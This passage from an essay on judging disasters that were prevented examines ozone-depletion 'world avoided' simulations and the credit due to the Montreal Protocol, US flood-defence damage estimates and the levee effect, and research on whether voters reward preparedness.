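Ozone is a form of oxygen with three atoms in each molecule instead of two. About 90% of it is in the stratosphere, the layer of air above the weather. There it absorbs most of the sun's harmful ultraviolet radiation. Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) are compounds of chlorine, fluorine and carbon that manufacturers once used in refrigerators, spray cans and foams. They are so stable that CFC-11 lasts about 45 years in the atmosphere and CFC-12 about 100, long enough for air currents to carry them to the stratosphere, where ultraviolet light breaks them apart and frees their chlorine.

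A free chlorine atom takes one oxygen atom from an ozone molecule, leaving ordinary oxygen and a molecule of chlorine monoxide. Over the poles, two chlorine monoxide molecules join, and sunlight splits the pair, freeing both chlorine atoms to destroy more ozone. Each cycle turns two ozone molecules into three of ordinary oxygen. Bromine, which comes from fire-extinguishing chemicals called halons and some other compounds, is about 60 times as destructive as chlorine, atom for atom.

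Most of the chlorine in the stratosphere is normally bound in compounds that don't react with ozone. In the Antarctic winter, however, a ring of strong winds called the polar vortex traps air cold enough for clouds to form, and reactions on the cloud particles convert the chlorine into more reactive forms. When the sun returns in spring, this chlorine quickly destroys ozone, and an ozone hole forms. Scientists define the hole's edge as 220 Dobson units, a measure of the ozone overhead in which 100 units would make a layer 1 millimetre thick at ground level. The global average in 1980 was about 310 units.

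The chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland proposed in 1974 that CFCs could deplete ozone, and they later shared a Nobel Prize for this work. British scientists reported the Antarctic ozone hole in 1985, and over the next two years researchers worked out how chlorine and bromine could cause it. Governments agreed on the Montreal Protocol in September 1987, and most of the cuts in production came later.

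The damage was therefore visible before the main effort began, so the explanation that there was no danger is much weaker here than it was for Y2K. But people had seen only a seasonal hole over an almost uninhabited continent. The claim that a global loss would have followed is a prediction that needs its own evidence.

### Physical and political counterfactuals

An evaluator of the treaty has to estimate how much people would have emitted without it and what a given amount of extra emissions would have done to the atmosphere. Since some ozone loss happened anyway, the treaty's credit is for reducing expected losses.

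Chemistry and physics limit the possible answers to the physical question, and researchers can check their models against measurements. The political question depends on what firms, consumers and governments would have done, and nobody has a tested model of that. A simulation of the world avoided has to start by assuming an answer to the political question.

### Newman's simulation

For *What would have happened to the ozone layer...*, Newman, Oman and colleagues (2009) used a NASA model that divides the atmosphere into cells of 2 degrees of latitude by 2.5 degrees of longitude, in 55 levels up to 80 kilometres. The model tracks 35 gases, and its chemistry, heat and winds affect one another. Ozone warms the stratosphere by absorbing sunlight, so losing ozone cools the air and shifts the winds. These changes affect where the remaining ozone goes and how quickly chlorine destroys it.

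Michael Prather and colleagues had published a similar calculation in 1996, but their model had fixed winds. They stopped the simulation when global ozone had fallen by 10%, because they assumed that a loss that large would change the winds.

Newman's team compared four simulations:

| Simulation | Years | Ozone-depleting chemicals |
|---|---|---|
| Reference past | 1950–2004 | As observed |
| Reference future | 1996–2099 | Best estimate under the treaty |
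| Fixed chlorine | 1960–2100 | Held at the 1960 level |
| World avoided | 1974–2065 | Production grows 3% a year |

All four simulations follow the same scenario for carbon dioxide, methane and nitrous oxide, so the difference between the world avoided and the reference future comes almost entirely from the ozone-depleting chemicals.

In the world avoided, production of CFCs, halons and several related chemicals grows by 3% a year from 1974. By 2020 it is nearly four times the 1974 level, and by 2065 about fifteen times. This growth is much slower than that of CFC production before 1974, which was 12–17% a year.

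The team measured the resulting pollution in parts per billion of chlorine in the stratosphere, counting bromine as the equivalent amount of chlorine. The natural level is about 1.2. With the treaty, the level peaked at about 4.3 around 2002 and was expected to fall to 3.8 by 2020. In the simulated world without regulation, it reaches 11.5 in 2020 and 29.6 in 2050.

In the simulation, global ozone falls 17% below its 1980 level by 2020 and 67% below it by 2065. An ozone hole has opened over the Arctic by 2020. Shortly before 2040, the global average drops below 220 Dobson units, the level that now marks the edge of the Antarctic hole.

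In the tropics, ozone in the lower stratosphere declines slowly until the early 2050s, then collapses to almost nothing by 2058. Stronger upward flow of air cools that layer until it is cold enough for the reactions that cause the Antarctic ozone hole. As ozone disappears, the layer absorbs less sunlight and cools further, which speeds up the loss.

Newman and colleagues calculated the UV index, a scale of how strongly sunlight burns skin, for a clear midsummer noon in the northern middle latitudes. Values of 11 or more count as extreme. Without regulation, the index approaches 15 by 2040 and passes 30 by 2065, when light skin would begin to burn in about 5 minutes instead of 15.

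### Other simulations of the world avoided

Prather's group assumed that the chemicals would grow by 5–7% a year and calculated a 10% loss of global ozone as early as 1999. In 2008 Olaf Morgenstern and colleagues set chlorine at 9 parts per billion instead of simulating growth over time. They calculated ozone losses of more than 35% in the upper stratosphere and more than 20% over both poles.

All three studies include an atmosphere with about 9 parts per billion of chlorine, but Prather's group dates it to about 2002, Newman's to about 2019 and Morgenstern's to about 2030. The dates differ mainly because the researchers made different assumptions about how much of the ozone-depleting chemicals people would have produced, so even the timing of the physical damage depends on the political counterfactual.

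Newman and colleagues accept that nobody can predict how much levels of ozone-depleting chemicals would have risen, and suggest that readers choose the level they find plausible from the range in the simulation. Ozone falls roughly in proportion to chlorine, so slower growth would mostly delay the damage. If production grew by 3% a year, it would reach four times its 1974 level in about 2021. At 1.5%, it would take until about 2067, although the rise in chlorine would be delayed less than the rise in production because the gases accumulate.

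Garcia, Kinnison and Marsh (2012), in *"World avoided" simulations with the Whole Atmosphere Community Climate Model*, repeated the exercise with a different model and a somewhat different scenario. They let the chemicals grow by 3.5% a year from 1985. By 2070, about 100 Dobson units of ozone remain over the tropics and middle latitudes and fewer than 50 over Antarctica, and the UV index in the tropics exceeds 35. Ozone in the tropics also drops suddenly in their model, driven by reactions on cold particles there. When they switched off those reactions, ozone still collapsed, but later.

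Their model also includes a deep ocean, so they could calculate the effect on climate. CFCs are powerful greenhouse gases. By 2070 the ozone-depleting chemicals trap nearly as much extra heat as carbon dioxide, methane and nitrous oxide combined in the team's moderate scenario. Together, all these gases have warmed the surface by more than 2°C in the tropics and 6°C in the Arctic since the start of the century.

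### What if people had waited?

It is hard to believe that people would have kept increasing production until 2065 while the ozone layer collapsed. A more realistic baseline is that they would have acted late, like the computer owners who chose to wait for their machines to fail before fixing them. Garcia and colleagues tested an extreme version, in which all emissions stop at once in 2057.

In the lower stratosphere over the tropics, ozone recovers within a few years because the chemicals that release chlorine and bromine there are short-lived. One of them, methyl chloroform, falls by more than 90% between 2057 and 2070. CFC-12 falls by only about 12% in that time. The ozone losses over the poles and much of the extra warming last until the simulation ends in 2070.

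Acting late would have worked far worse for the ozone layer than it did for most office computers, because nobody can remove CFCs from the stratosphere, and much of what people had already released would have stayed there for a century. Compared with acting late, regulation deserves credit for preventing the damage that would have built up before people acted and for avoiding the decades of recovery afterwards, but not for preventing the whole simulated collapse.

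### Why the models deserve some trust

Researchers cannot check a simulation of a world that never existed against measurements, but they can run the same model with the chemicals that people really emitted and compare the result with the observed atmosphere. Newman and colleagues' reference past, a simulation of this kind, reproduces the growth of the Antarctic ozone hole, including the complete loss of ozone at some heights that balloon instruments had recorded by 2000. In their reference future, chlorine peaks at 3.4 parts per billion and then declines by 0.8% a year. Satellite measurements gave about 3.6 parts per billion in 2006, with the same rate of decline.

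The model has slightly too much ozone overall, and its Antarctic vortex is too cold and lasts too long. But these errors are small compared with a two-thirds loss of the ozone layer.

Agreement between models is also useful evidence, though weaker than it may seem. Newman's team ran the same scenario on a simpler model that ignores differences in longitude, and found nearly the same losses after 2000 and the same tropical collapse. Garcia and colleagues call their model "completely independent", but both teams took many of their reaction rates from successive editions of the same reference work, so an error in those laboratory measurements could have affected both.

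Another reason for caution is that the simulations go far beyond anything observed. Researchers have tested these models in an atmosphere with up to about 4 parts per billion of chlorine, and the world avoided has almost 30 by 2050. The chemistry behind the tropical collapse is familiar from Antarctica, but nobody has seen it in the tropics. The 17% loss by 2020 is more trustworthy than the 67% loss by 2065 because it requires less extrapolation. It is also close to the 15–18% loss that a 1979 NASA report predicted if CFCs added 5.5 to 7 parts per billion of chlorine. That agreement is partly luck, because the reactions on polar clouds were not yet known in 1979.

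Newman and colleagues list several other limits of their simulation. They fixed sea temperatures and the concentrations of CFCs near the ground in advance, and left out most of the chemistry of the lower atmosphere. Faster circulation in the stratosphere would have destroyed CFCs somewhat sooner, so fixing their concentrations probably makes the damage look a little too severe.

### Is the ozone layer recovering?

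The models also predict that ozone will return as the chemicals decline. Scientists can test this prediction because it is about the real world. Levels of ozone-depleting substances over Antarctica have fallen by about a third since 2000, relative to their level before the hole appeared, according to the World Meteorological Organization's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend*.

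The ozone hole in a single year is weak evidence about recovery, because weather strongly affects the hole. WMO (2026) reported that the 2025 hole was the fourth or fifth weakest since 1992, and that the greatest ozone shortage that season was more than 25% below the 1990–2010 average. A year later the hole was the seventh-largest in 48 years of monitoring, covering an average of 9.6 million square miles during the peak season, more than twice the area of the United States.

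NOAA (2026), the American weather and ocean agency, blamed an unusually strong polar vortex for the size of the 2026 hole. Paul Newman, who led the 2009 study, estimated that the hole could have been 1 to 2 million square miles larger if the chemicals had remained at their peak level of 2000. His estimate is also a counterfactual, but its baseline is much more modest than that of the world avoided. Someone judging the treaty by the size of the hole in a single year might conclude from 2026 that it had failed, or from 2025 that the problem was nearly over.

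*Fingerprinting the recovery of Antarctic ozone* (Wang, Solomon and colleagues, *Nature*, 2025) dealt with the weather more rigorously, with a method climate scientists use to separate human influence from natural variation. Falling levels of the chemicals should raise ozone more in some months and at some heights than in others, a pattern that random weather is unlikely to produce. The team calculated this "fingerprint" with models and then found it in satellite measurements made since 2005. Solomon put the confidence that the hole is recovering at 95%.

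Ozone fell as chlorine rose and is now returning as chlorine falls, in the pattern the chemistry predicts. This makes it hard to argue that the hole was a natural cycle, and it strengthens the case that more chlorine would have destroyed more ozone. But the pattern would look the same whether chlorine fell because of the treaty or because every manufacturer had changed its products voluntarily.

The ozone layer is still decades away from full recovery. WMO and the UN Environment Programme publish a scientific assessment of it every four years. The 2022 edition projected that ozone would return to its 1980 level by around 2066 over the Antarctic, 2045 over the Arctic and 2040 elsewhere, if current policies stayed in place. The full 2026 report is due at the end of the year, according to NOAA's *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2026).

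Reimann, Western and colleagues (2026) report in *Continuing Industrial Emissions are Delaying the Recovery of the Stratospheric Ozone Layer* that one exemption in the treaty is slowing the recovery. The treaty does not restrict ozone-depleting substances that factories use as raw material for other chemicals, because its drafters assumed that only 0.5% of them would escape.

### From emissions to skin cancer

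Ozone loss harms people mainly by letting in more ultraviolet radiation. Newman and colleagues calculated that, without regulation, DNA-damaging radiation in the northern middle latitudes would have risen by about 550% between 1980 and 2065. They did not estimate how many people would have developed cancer.

In *Skin Cancer Risks Avoided by the Montreal Protocol* (2013), Arjan van Dijk and colleagues estimated how many skin cancers the treaty would prevent. They used a British chemistry-climate model to project the ozone layer under emissions with and without the treaty. From this they calculated how much ultraviolet radiation would reach the ground in different parts of the world, giving more weight to the wavelengths that cause the most skin cancer. They then converted people's accumulated exposure into cancer rates, using what is known about how the disease depends on dose and age, and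 multiplied by population. By 2030, they estimated, the treaty and its amendments would be preventing about 2 million cases of skin cancer a year, or 14% of the cases expected without them. This implies roughly 14 million cases a year without the treaty and 12 million with it.

Each step adds uncertainty, and the step from radiation to cancer depends on behaviour. Estimates like this usually assume people would spend as much time in the sun as before. If they burned in a third of the time, many would cover up or stay indoors, which would prevent some cancers but make life less pleasant. In the terms used for Y2K, this would be other protection. On the other hand, skin cancer often takes decades to develop, so a count for 2030 leaves out most of the harm that the later ozone losses would have done.

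### A world without the warning

In Newman's simulation, CFC production grows steadily from 1974 because nobody warned that year that CFCs were dangerous. The simulation removes Molina and Rowland's discovery and everything people did in response, including the treaty. The result therefore measures the value of the science and the regulation together, although Newman and colleagues describe it as a baseline for judging international agreements.

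People had acted to reduce CFC use long before the global treaty of 1987. Reported world production of the two main CFCs peaked in 1974 and did not return to that level for more than a decade. Some consumers gave up spray cans, which were then one of the largest uses of CFCs. The United States banned CFCs in most spray cans in 1978, and Sweden, Canada and Norway adopted similar bans around the same time. None of these measures needed a global treaty, but production began to rise again in the 1980s as other uses grew.

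Garcia's scenario comes closer to isolating the treaty's effect. It starts from the actual levels of the chemicals in the mid-1980s, which already reflect the earlier bans and the drop in spray-can use. The ozone layer still collapses around the middle of the century. This is the best evidence that the early measures would not have been enough if growth had then continued at 3.5% a year. But continued growth is a big assumption, because the ozone hole had just alarmed the public and governments, and some governments would surely have done more even without a treaty.

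Newman's scenario is not quite right for valuing Molina and Rowland's 1974 discovery either. British scientists found the ozone hole by measuring ozone from the ground, which they could have done even if nobody had suspected CFCs, and other researchers would probably have found the cause eventually. A fairer baseline is therefore a world in which the discovery came perhaps a decade or two later, rather than never.

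Such a delay could still have done great harm. If production had kept growing by 12% a year after 1974, it would have been about three and a half times as high by 1985. At 17% a year, it would have been more than five times as high. Growth that fast would probably have slowed as markets filled up, but actual production barely grew over those years.

### How much credit belongs to the treaty?

The economists James Murdoch and Todd Sandler argued that the treaty's early effect may have been small. In *The Voluntary Provision of a Pure Public Good* (1997), they treated the ozone layer as a public good, which benefits every country whether or not that country helps protect it. This gives countries a reason to leave the work to others, but a country may still cut its emissions if it expects to gain more from the cuts than they cost. Murdoch and Sandler worked out what pattern of cuts this self-interest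 would produce, and found that countries' reductions in the late 1980s were consistent with it. On their reading, the treaty mostly formalized cuts that countries were already willing to make.

Ulrich Wagner challenged Murdoch and Sandler's conclusion in 2009 in a paper that added a question mark to their title. He objected that much of their emissions data was imputed, meaning estimated rather than measured. Imputed data can create false patterns. For instance, if an analyst estimates a country's emissions from its income, emissions will appear to depend on income in later studies even if the real figures show no such relationship. Murdoch and Sandler replied the same year.

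Even perfect data would not show whether countries would have made the cuts without a treaty. The cuts fit their self-interest, but governments had been negotiating since the early 1980s, and countries and firms may have cut early because they expected binding limits. A government can also act in its own interest more easily if it knows that its competitors will face the same rules.

The prospect of regulation made CFC substitutes worth developing, so their availability alone does not show that the treaty was unnecessary. DuPont, the largest producer of CFCs, looked for alternatives in the 1970s but cut back the work around 1980, when further regulation seemed unlikely. In 1986 it said that substitutes could be ready in about five years if there was a market for them, and in 1988 it announced that it would stop making CFCs. The substitutes made the treaty affordable, but they cost more than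 CFCs, and few customers would have paid extra without rules that forced their competitors to do the same.

Murdoch and Sandler's argument is also about early cuts, and much of the benefit came from later ones. In an earlier estimate of skin cancer, published in 1996, Harry Slaper and colleagues separated the effects of early and later cuts. They found that rates could quadruple by 2100 with no restrictions and double under the original 1987 terms. Under the much stricter 1992 amendments, the increase would peak at almost 10% around 2060. By these figures, the original treaty prevents about two thirds of the extra cancers expected by 2100, and the amendments prevent most of the rest.

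Self-interest is a less convincing explanation for why poorer countries switched, since they had less money to spend on a distant danger. The treaty has a fund that helps them pay for the change, and in November 2026 its members agreed on $695 million for 2027–2029, including $335 million carried over from earlier years. Countries that would have switched anyway might still accept the money, so accepting it does not prove they needed it. But it is hard to see who would have organised the payments without a treaty.

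An evaluator can at least show how much the treaty's share of the credit depends on what would have happened without it. In Newman's scenario, chlorine is at 11.5 parts per billion in 2020, compared with the 3.8 expected with the treaty, so the science and the regulation together prevented 7.7. Suppose that with the warning but no treaty, national bans and new products would have held chlorine to 6. The treaty's share is then 2.2 of the 7.7, or 29%. If chlorine would have reached 10 instead, the share is 6.2, or 81%. The 6 and the 10 are both invented, and the atmospheric models provide no basis for choosing between them.

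Shares calculated this way can add up to more than 100% when one cause depends on another. If the treaty would never have existed without the scientific warning, removing the warning also removes the treaty. The warning then gets credit for all 7.7 parts per billion, even though the treaty separately gets credit for 2.2 or 6.2 of them. In the example of the fielder and the wall, the separate credits added up to less than the whole because each could replace the other.

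## Flood defences tested by real floods

The danger from a flood is easier to establish than the harm avoided by ending CFC production, because nobody can observe a world in which manufacturers kept making CFCs. When a river rises against a levee, a bank that keeps it off the land, a gauge records the height of the water and a map shows which streets lie below that height. These records show that the particular flood was dangerous, but an evaluator still has to estimate what the water would have done without the levee.

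The US Army Corps of Engineers, which builds and runs much of the country's flood protection, estimates the flood damage it has prevented and reports the figure to Congress every year. Comiskey (2005), in *Overview of Flood Damages Prevented by U.S. Army Corps of Engineers*, put the total for 1928 to 2000 at about $710 billion, adjusted for inflation. He credited this to 383 reservoirs and 8,500 miles of levees, and calculated a return of $6.35 for every dollar invested.

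### From water level to dollars

The Corps calls its measure "damages prevented". Engineers take the river's peak level at a gauge, then calculate how high the water would have risen without the project. For a dam, they add back the water that the reservoir held. A stage-damage curve gives the total damage along a stretch of river at each water level. The engineers read the damage at both levels from this curve and subtract the lower figure from the higher.

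To draw the curve, surveyors list the buildings on the floodplain, with their type, value and ground-floor height. A second curve, the depth-damage curve, gives the share of a building's value that each depth of water destroys. Engineers apply it to every building on the list and add up the losses.

Suppose a levee protects a town of 400 houses worth $200,000 each. A flood comes and the levee holds, although seepage puts a foot of water into 20 houses. A model of the same flood without the levee puts 4 feet of water into 100 houses and 1 foot into the other 300. If 4 feet of water destroys 40% of a house's value and 1 foot destroys 15%, the sum is:

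| | Houses under 4 feet | Houses under 1 foot | Damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without the levee (model) | 100 | 300 | $17 million |
| With the levee (observed) | 0 | 20 | $0.6 million |
| Damages prevented | | | $16.4 million |

The Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) makes similar calculations for smaller projects, such as raising houses or widening channels. Its *Loss Avoidance Studies* defines the result as the losses avoided because of a project. FEMA's *Evaluating Losses Avoided through Acquisition Projects* (2010) describes one such study, of 54 repeatedly flooded properties that local governments in Milwaukee County had bought. In northern California, FEMA found that six projects costing $48.0 million had avoided $46.9 million of losses, or 98 cents for each dollar spent.

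Many Corps districts have relied on curves that engineers drew when the project was new, adjusting them for inflation but seldom for new buildings. Evans's *Calculating Annual Flood Damages Reduced using the Corps Water Management System* describes a newer method that some districts now use. Engineers simulate the actual flood twice, with and without the dams and levees, over an up-to-date map of property. In its first test, on two reservoirs in the upper Susquehanna basin, the new method's estimate of the damage prevented was 250% higher than the old one's.

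### The Mississippi in 2011

The flood of spring 2011 tested the lower Mississippi's defences more than any earlier flood had. The US Army Corps of Engineers filled reservoirs almost to capacity and opened three floodways, which are areas of land that take in river water to lower the river elsewhere. At one of them, Birds Point–New Madrid in Missouri, engineers blew up a levee and flooded about 130,000 acres of farmland.

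The Corps later estimated that the flood had caused $2.8 billion of damage and that levees and floodwalls had prevented another $234 billion (KRCU Public Radio, *More Than $2.8B In Damages From 2011 Flood*, 2013). According to the same study, the flood still affected more than 21,000 homes and businesses (Sainz, *$2.8B damages in 2011 Mississippi River flood*, 2013).

The flood also damaged the defences. ENR's *Heavy Flood Season in U.S. Leaves $2 Billion Bill* reported that the Corps had found 2,534 places that needed attention, including at least 160 that could not withstand another flood. The levees had just held in their most severe test, but they offered less protection than before until someone paid for the repairs.

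The $234 billion is about a third of the total that Comiskey gave for the previous seven decades, though the two figures use different years' prices. It is so large partly because the Corps counts the damage that the towns, farms and factories beside the river in 2011 would have suffered without the defences in front of them. But if the federal system had never existed, many of those buildings would not have been there. Local levee boards, which had been building levees long before Congress authorised the system in 1928, would also have built more of their own.

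### New Orleans after Katrina

In 2005 the levees and floodwalls of New Orleans failed during Hurricane Katrina, and 80% of the city flooded. The US Army Corps of Engineers then rebuilt the defences as a ring of levees, walls, gates and pumps. The work cost $18.2 billion at 2020 prices, according to the Coastal Protection and Restoration Authority (2025), the Louisiana agency that worked on it with the Corps.

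New Orleans stayed largely dry when Hurricane Ida arrived in August 2021. Outside the ring, the storm overwhelmed some levees to the south (Reuters, *New Orleans avoids major flooding thanks to levees built after Katrina*), and areas outside the city stayed flooded long after it had passed (Parker 2021, *New Orleans levees passed their first major test*). Comparing the city with these areas is like comparing prepared and unprepared countries in Y2K, but the comparison is imperfect because the southern communities are nearer the sea and faced a more severe storm.

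The Corps's own account of Ida was fairly modest. In a briefing titled *Hurricane Ida and New Orleans*, Jones (2021), the emergency manager of the Corps's New Orleans district, went through the city place by place. Without the rebuilding, one area would have had no levees and would probably have flooded. Elsewhere, waves or surge (the sea water that a storm pushes ashore) might have come over the old defences, and two canals would have overflowed at various points.

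Fisher and Root (2021), in *In hardest slam since Katrina, New Orleans's levees stand firm*, credited both the new defences and the character of the storm, Hurricane Ida. Ida was stronger than Katrina when it reached land, as Ernst Rauch of the reinsurance company Munich Re pointed out in Scientific American's *Rebuilt New Orleans Levees Saved Lives and Property*, but wind speed is a poor guide to surge. Katrina was a much larger storm and had pushed far more water towards the city, so the good outcome in 2021 was partly luck.

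Hurricane Isaac, an earlier and weaker storm, struck in 2012, when the defences were nearly complete. An analysis described in Purdue University's *Twenty years after Katrina, study finds that Louisiana's flood defenses cut expected damages by 60%* found that they prevented up to $165 billion of damage. At the top of that range, Isaac, a Category 1 hurricane, would have been about as destructive as Katrina without the new defences. That is not impossible, since much of the flooding in 2005 came from walls that collapsed, some of them before the water reached the top. Any such estimate depends heavily on whether the modeller assumes that the old walls would have held.

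The Purdue University analysis compares the present defences with a scenario in which Louisiana made no improvements after 2005. This baseline is useful for valuing the whole programme, but the scenario is unlikely. Somebody would surely have strengthened the walls after Katrina, and if nobody had, fewer people would have moved back.

### Years without a flood

In most years no flood reaches the levee, so the count of damages prevented is zero even though the levee has reduced the risk. The usual remedy is to average the damage prevented over all the floods that might have come, weighting each by its probability. The US Army Corps of Engineers does this when it plans a project. A manual from its Institute for Water Resources shows how to combine the frequency of each water level with the damage at that level to get the expected damage per year.

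Suppose that in any year the invented town has a 4% chance of a flood like the recorded one and a 1% chance of a larger flood. The larger flood would pour over the levee and do $40 million of damage, the same as it would do without the levee.

| Flood in a given year | Chance | Damage without the levee | Damage with the levee |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95% | $0 | $0 |
| Like the recorded one | 4% | $17 million | $0.6 million |
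| Larger | 1% | $40 million | $40 million |
| Expected per year | | $1,080,000 | $424,000 |

The levee therefore earns $656,000 of credit every year, whether or not there is a flood. This is the reduction in expected losses, the measure of credit for work that makes disasters milder. Counting only real floods gives the same long-run average, because $16.4 million once in 25 years is $656,000 a year. But there is a 36% chance that no flood of that size comes in the first 25 years, which would leave the levee with no credit for that period.

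This makes FEMA's result for northern California look better. The projects had almost paid for themselves in past floods and would still be there for future ones. But people tend to study a project after a flood has tested it, so a collection of such studies will overstate what the average project has saved so far.

A weakness of averaging is that it requires estimating the chance of floods that hardly ever happen. In 80 years of river records, an engineer should expect to find fewer than one flood of a size that has a 1% chance of happening each year. The New Orleans defences are meant to withstand a storm that rare. Even if the 1% estimate is right, there is a 26% chance of a worse storm within 30 years.

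### The levee effect

A levee makes the land behind it safer, so people build there. Planners call this the levee effect. It undermines the count of damages prevented, because the count includes every building behind the levee, even those that would not have been built without it. Comiskey acknowledges that new building may cancel out the reduction in damage, although one can also argue that the levee has made the land worth building on.

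The effect can be large enough to reverse the result. Suppose that without the levee only a quarter of the town's 400 houses would exist, spread over the land in the same way. The smaller flood would then do $4.25 million of damage and the larger one $10 million, for an expected loss of $270,000 a year. With the levee and all 400 houses, the expected loss is $424,000 a year. The levee therefore raises expected losses, even though by the Corps's method it would save $656,000 a year.

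Both figures are correct for their own baseline. If the town is deciding whether to maintain the levee, the houses are already there and it stands to lose $656,000 a year. If the question is whether anyone should have built the levee, the fair comparison is with the smaller town, and it should include what 300 households gained by living where they wanted to and what it cost to put them there. The National Research Council's *Analytical Methods and Approaches for Water Resources Project Planning* (2004) describes a case in which owners would leave land undeveloped unless a flood project in effect subsidised them to build on it. Houses on such land add to the damages prevented in the next flood, but they are not evidence that the project was worthwhile.

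An out-of-date curve drawn before the levee went up has the advantage of leaving out the buildings that the levee attracted. Comiskey treats this omission as an error that makes the Corps's figures too low, and cites a 1977 flood in Frankfort, Kentucky, for which updated curves raised the damage estimate by about 270%. He is right if people would have built there without the levee, but if the levee drew them, updating the list of buildings makes the levee effect worse. Some of the increase that Evans reports for the Susquehanna may come from buildings that flood defences attracted, but nobody can tell how much without estimating what people would have built otherwise.

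### Who does the counting

The U.S. Army Corps of Engineers builds the defences, estimates how much damage they prevented and uses the estimate to promote its work. Its leaflet *Flood Risk Management* advertises $706 billion of damage prevented and "$6.48 in Benefits for every $1.00 Invested". Comiskey, who also worked for the Corps, calls the annual figures preliminary and unsuitable for detailed research. The leaflet should have included this warning.

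The figures may still be right. The method is public, and using a recorded water level leaves less room for invention than using a forecast. FEMA, which has a similar interest in good results, published its figure for California even though it fell just short of the cost. Comiskey also suggested that about ten districts survey the actual damage after a flood and compare it with what their curves had predicted. Such a survey can test whether 4 feet of water does as much damage as the curve implies, but not how many houses would have been there without the levee.

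Another way to check, without hydraulic models, is to see whether places that received more protection later suffered less damage. Andrew Healy and Neil Malhotra did this as part of a study of whether voters reward protection.

### Do voters reward protection?

Healy and Malhotra (2009), in *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, studied American counties over the five presidential elections from 1988 to 2004. For each county and election, they added up federal spending over the previous three years on relief, such as payments to farmers for lost crops, and on preparedness, such as flood-control works and emergency planning. They then tested whether the president's party did better where spending had risen. They adjusted for national swings and compared each county with itself over time, so lasting differences between counties could not produce the result.

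Raising relief spending from $1 to $10 per person in a county increased the vote share of the president's party there by about 0.77 percentage points. The researchers estimated that each additional vote took roughly $27,000 of relief. Preparedness spending had no detectable effect on votes. Its estimated effect was slightly negative, and even the top of the 95% range was less than a sixth of the estimate for relief.

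The government spent accordingly, paying out an average of $3.05 billion a year in relief and $195 million a year for preparedness between 1985 and 2004. Natural disasters did $16.5 billion of damage a year over the same period (all at 2008 prices).

Healy and Malhotra compared each county's disaster damage with the preparedness spending it had received over the previous two election cycles. They found that 1% more spending led to about 0.105% less damage. Damage averaged $47.0 billion per cycle, so the extra 1% saved about $49.4 million. It cost about $6.7 million, so each dollar saved about $7.37 in the next cycle alone.

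The protection lasts longer than that, but it wears out, and later savings are worth less than early ones. With 4% interest and 6% depreciation a year, each cycle's saving is worth about two thirds of the previous one, and the total is about $15 per dollar. The standard error they report implies a range of roughly $3 to $27, even if the method is sound. They also warn that $15 is an average, and that the next project will probably save less if the government has already built the most urgent ones.

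Even the low end of the estimate would justify the spending. The estimate also partly accounts for the levee effect, because it uses actual damage. If a new levee had drawn people onto the floodplain and they had been flooded within a few years, the estimate would have counted those losses against the levee. It would miss the effect of development that takes decades.

Several explanations for the voters' behaviour did not fit the data. If voters forgot earlier preparedness spending, spending in the year before an election should have won more votes, but it didn't. Uncertainty about which president deserved credit didn't explain the behaviour either, because voters did not reward even projects that began and ended within one presidential term. The best clue was that voters rewarded relief only when the money was paid directly to individuals. Preparedness spending almost never takes that form,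 so the data could not show whether voters would reward it if it did.

Healy and Malhotra suggest that voters may also be unable to judge how much damage the preparation prevented, but they could not test this directly.

### Later studies of voters

*Natural disasters and voter gratitude* (Morvan and Paty, 2024) found that French mayors were less likely to win re-election after a natural disaster. Prevention plans reduced the damage to their towns' budgets, but voters did not reward the mayors for them. After Germany's 2021 floods, politicians in office gained by promising money for reconstruction, according to *Disaster Relief Over Climate Action* on The Journal of Politics Blog.

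Results are more mixed for measures that reach households directly. *Voters Can Reward Climate Adaptation Policy* (Calacino and Martinez-Alvarez, 2025) examines a programme that helped households in Mexico City cope with water shortages. The party in charge had more support in neighbourhoods that received the programme than in similar ones that did not. But *Voter Responses to Climate Adaptation in High-Risk Communities* reports no average gain for incumbents when California stopped insurers from dropping homeowners in areas at risk of wildfire. Incumbents did gain modestly where insurers had previously caused little disruption.

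Gilens, Mendelberg and Short (2024) make the most direct challenge in *The Politics of Disaster Prevention*. They objected that Healy and Malhotra had inferred what voters wanted from how they voted. In their own survey of 2,932 Americans, 69% wanted the government to put prevention ahead of relief and 20% wanted the reverse. Respondents also rated imaginary governors. Some had increased spending on prevention or relief, funded by higher taxes and cuts elsewhere, and others had declined to do so. Increasing prevention spending improved a governor's rating 3.3 times as much as increasing relief spending.

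Survey answers commit respondents to nothing, so Gilens and colleagues also looked at real votes. Of 11 state referendums on disaster preparedness that legislatures had put to voters since 1990, nine (82%) passed, compared with 75% of such referendums on all subjects. The sample is so small that one more defeat would have put preparedness slightly below the average.

Some of these votes also followed disasters. In 2006, 64% of Californian voters approved $4.1 billion of borrowing for flood control, and Gilens and colleagues count this as support for prevention. Healy and Malhotra had used the same vote to show that people care about levees after a catastrophe, since its supporters had invoked Hurricane Katrina on the ballot. *Texas voters agree to spend more money on flood control* (Lee, 2025) reports that in November 2025, 70.5% of Texan voters approved $1 billion a year for 20 years for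 water supply and flood works. This case is just as ambiguous, because legislators put the measure on the ballot in the spring, but the vote came after floods in July had killed at least 135 people in the state.

The two sets of findings can be reconciled. Survey respondents are told that a governor spent money on prevention, and referendum voters are asked about such spending directly, but voters in an ordinary election may never hear of it. WashU's *Preparation versus relief* (2021), on research by Bechtel and Mannino, attributes opposition to preparedness to missing or mistaken information about its advantages, not to a lack of experience with disasters.

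*Do Voters Prefer Relief over Preparedness?* (Hartmann 2023) reports an experiment in southern Malawi, where floods come almost every year. Participants chose between imaginary parliamentary candidates after a flood. They gave candidates more credit for trying to provide relief than for trying to prepare. But when they learned that the preparations had reduced the damage, they valued preparedness about as much as effective relief. Real voters seldom get that information except from the politicians and agencies who want the credit.

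Politicians may misjudge voters as well. The 2035 Initiative's *Voters care about disaster preparedness just as much as relief* summarises research by Anderson, DeLeo and Taylor, who found that state legislators underestimated public support for preparedness. Legislators who expect no thanks for a levee have little reason to tell voters about it, so voters who would have thanked them may never hear of it.

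## Swine flu in 1976 and recombinant DNA, where protection was withdrawn

The withdrawal test looks at what happens after people stop or relax a protection, which can show how large the danger was. Nobody takes down a levee to find out how much damage it prevents, so the test relies on protections withdrawn for other reasons. The American government introduced two such protections in 1976: a vaccine against a new strain of influenza, and strict rules for experiments that moved genes between species. The feared disaster did not follow in either case.

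Sometimes the harm does appear after protection is withdrawn. In the mid-1970s most Japanese parents stopped having their children vaccinated against whooping cough after two infants died following the injection. Japan recorded about 400 cases and no deaths in 1974, but about 13,000 cases and 41 deaths in 1979.

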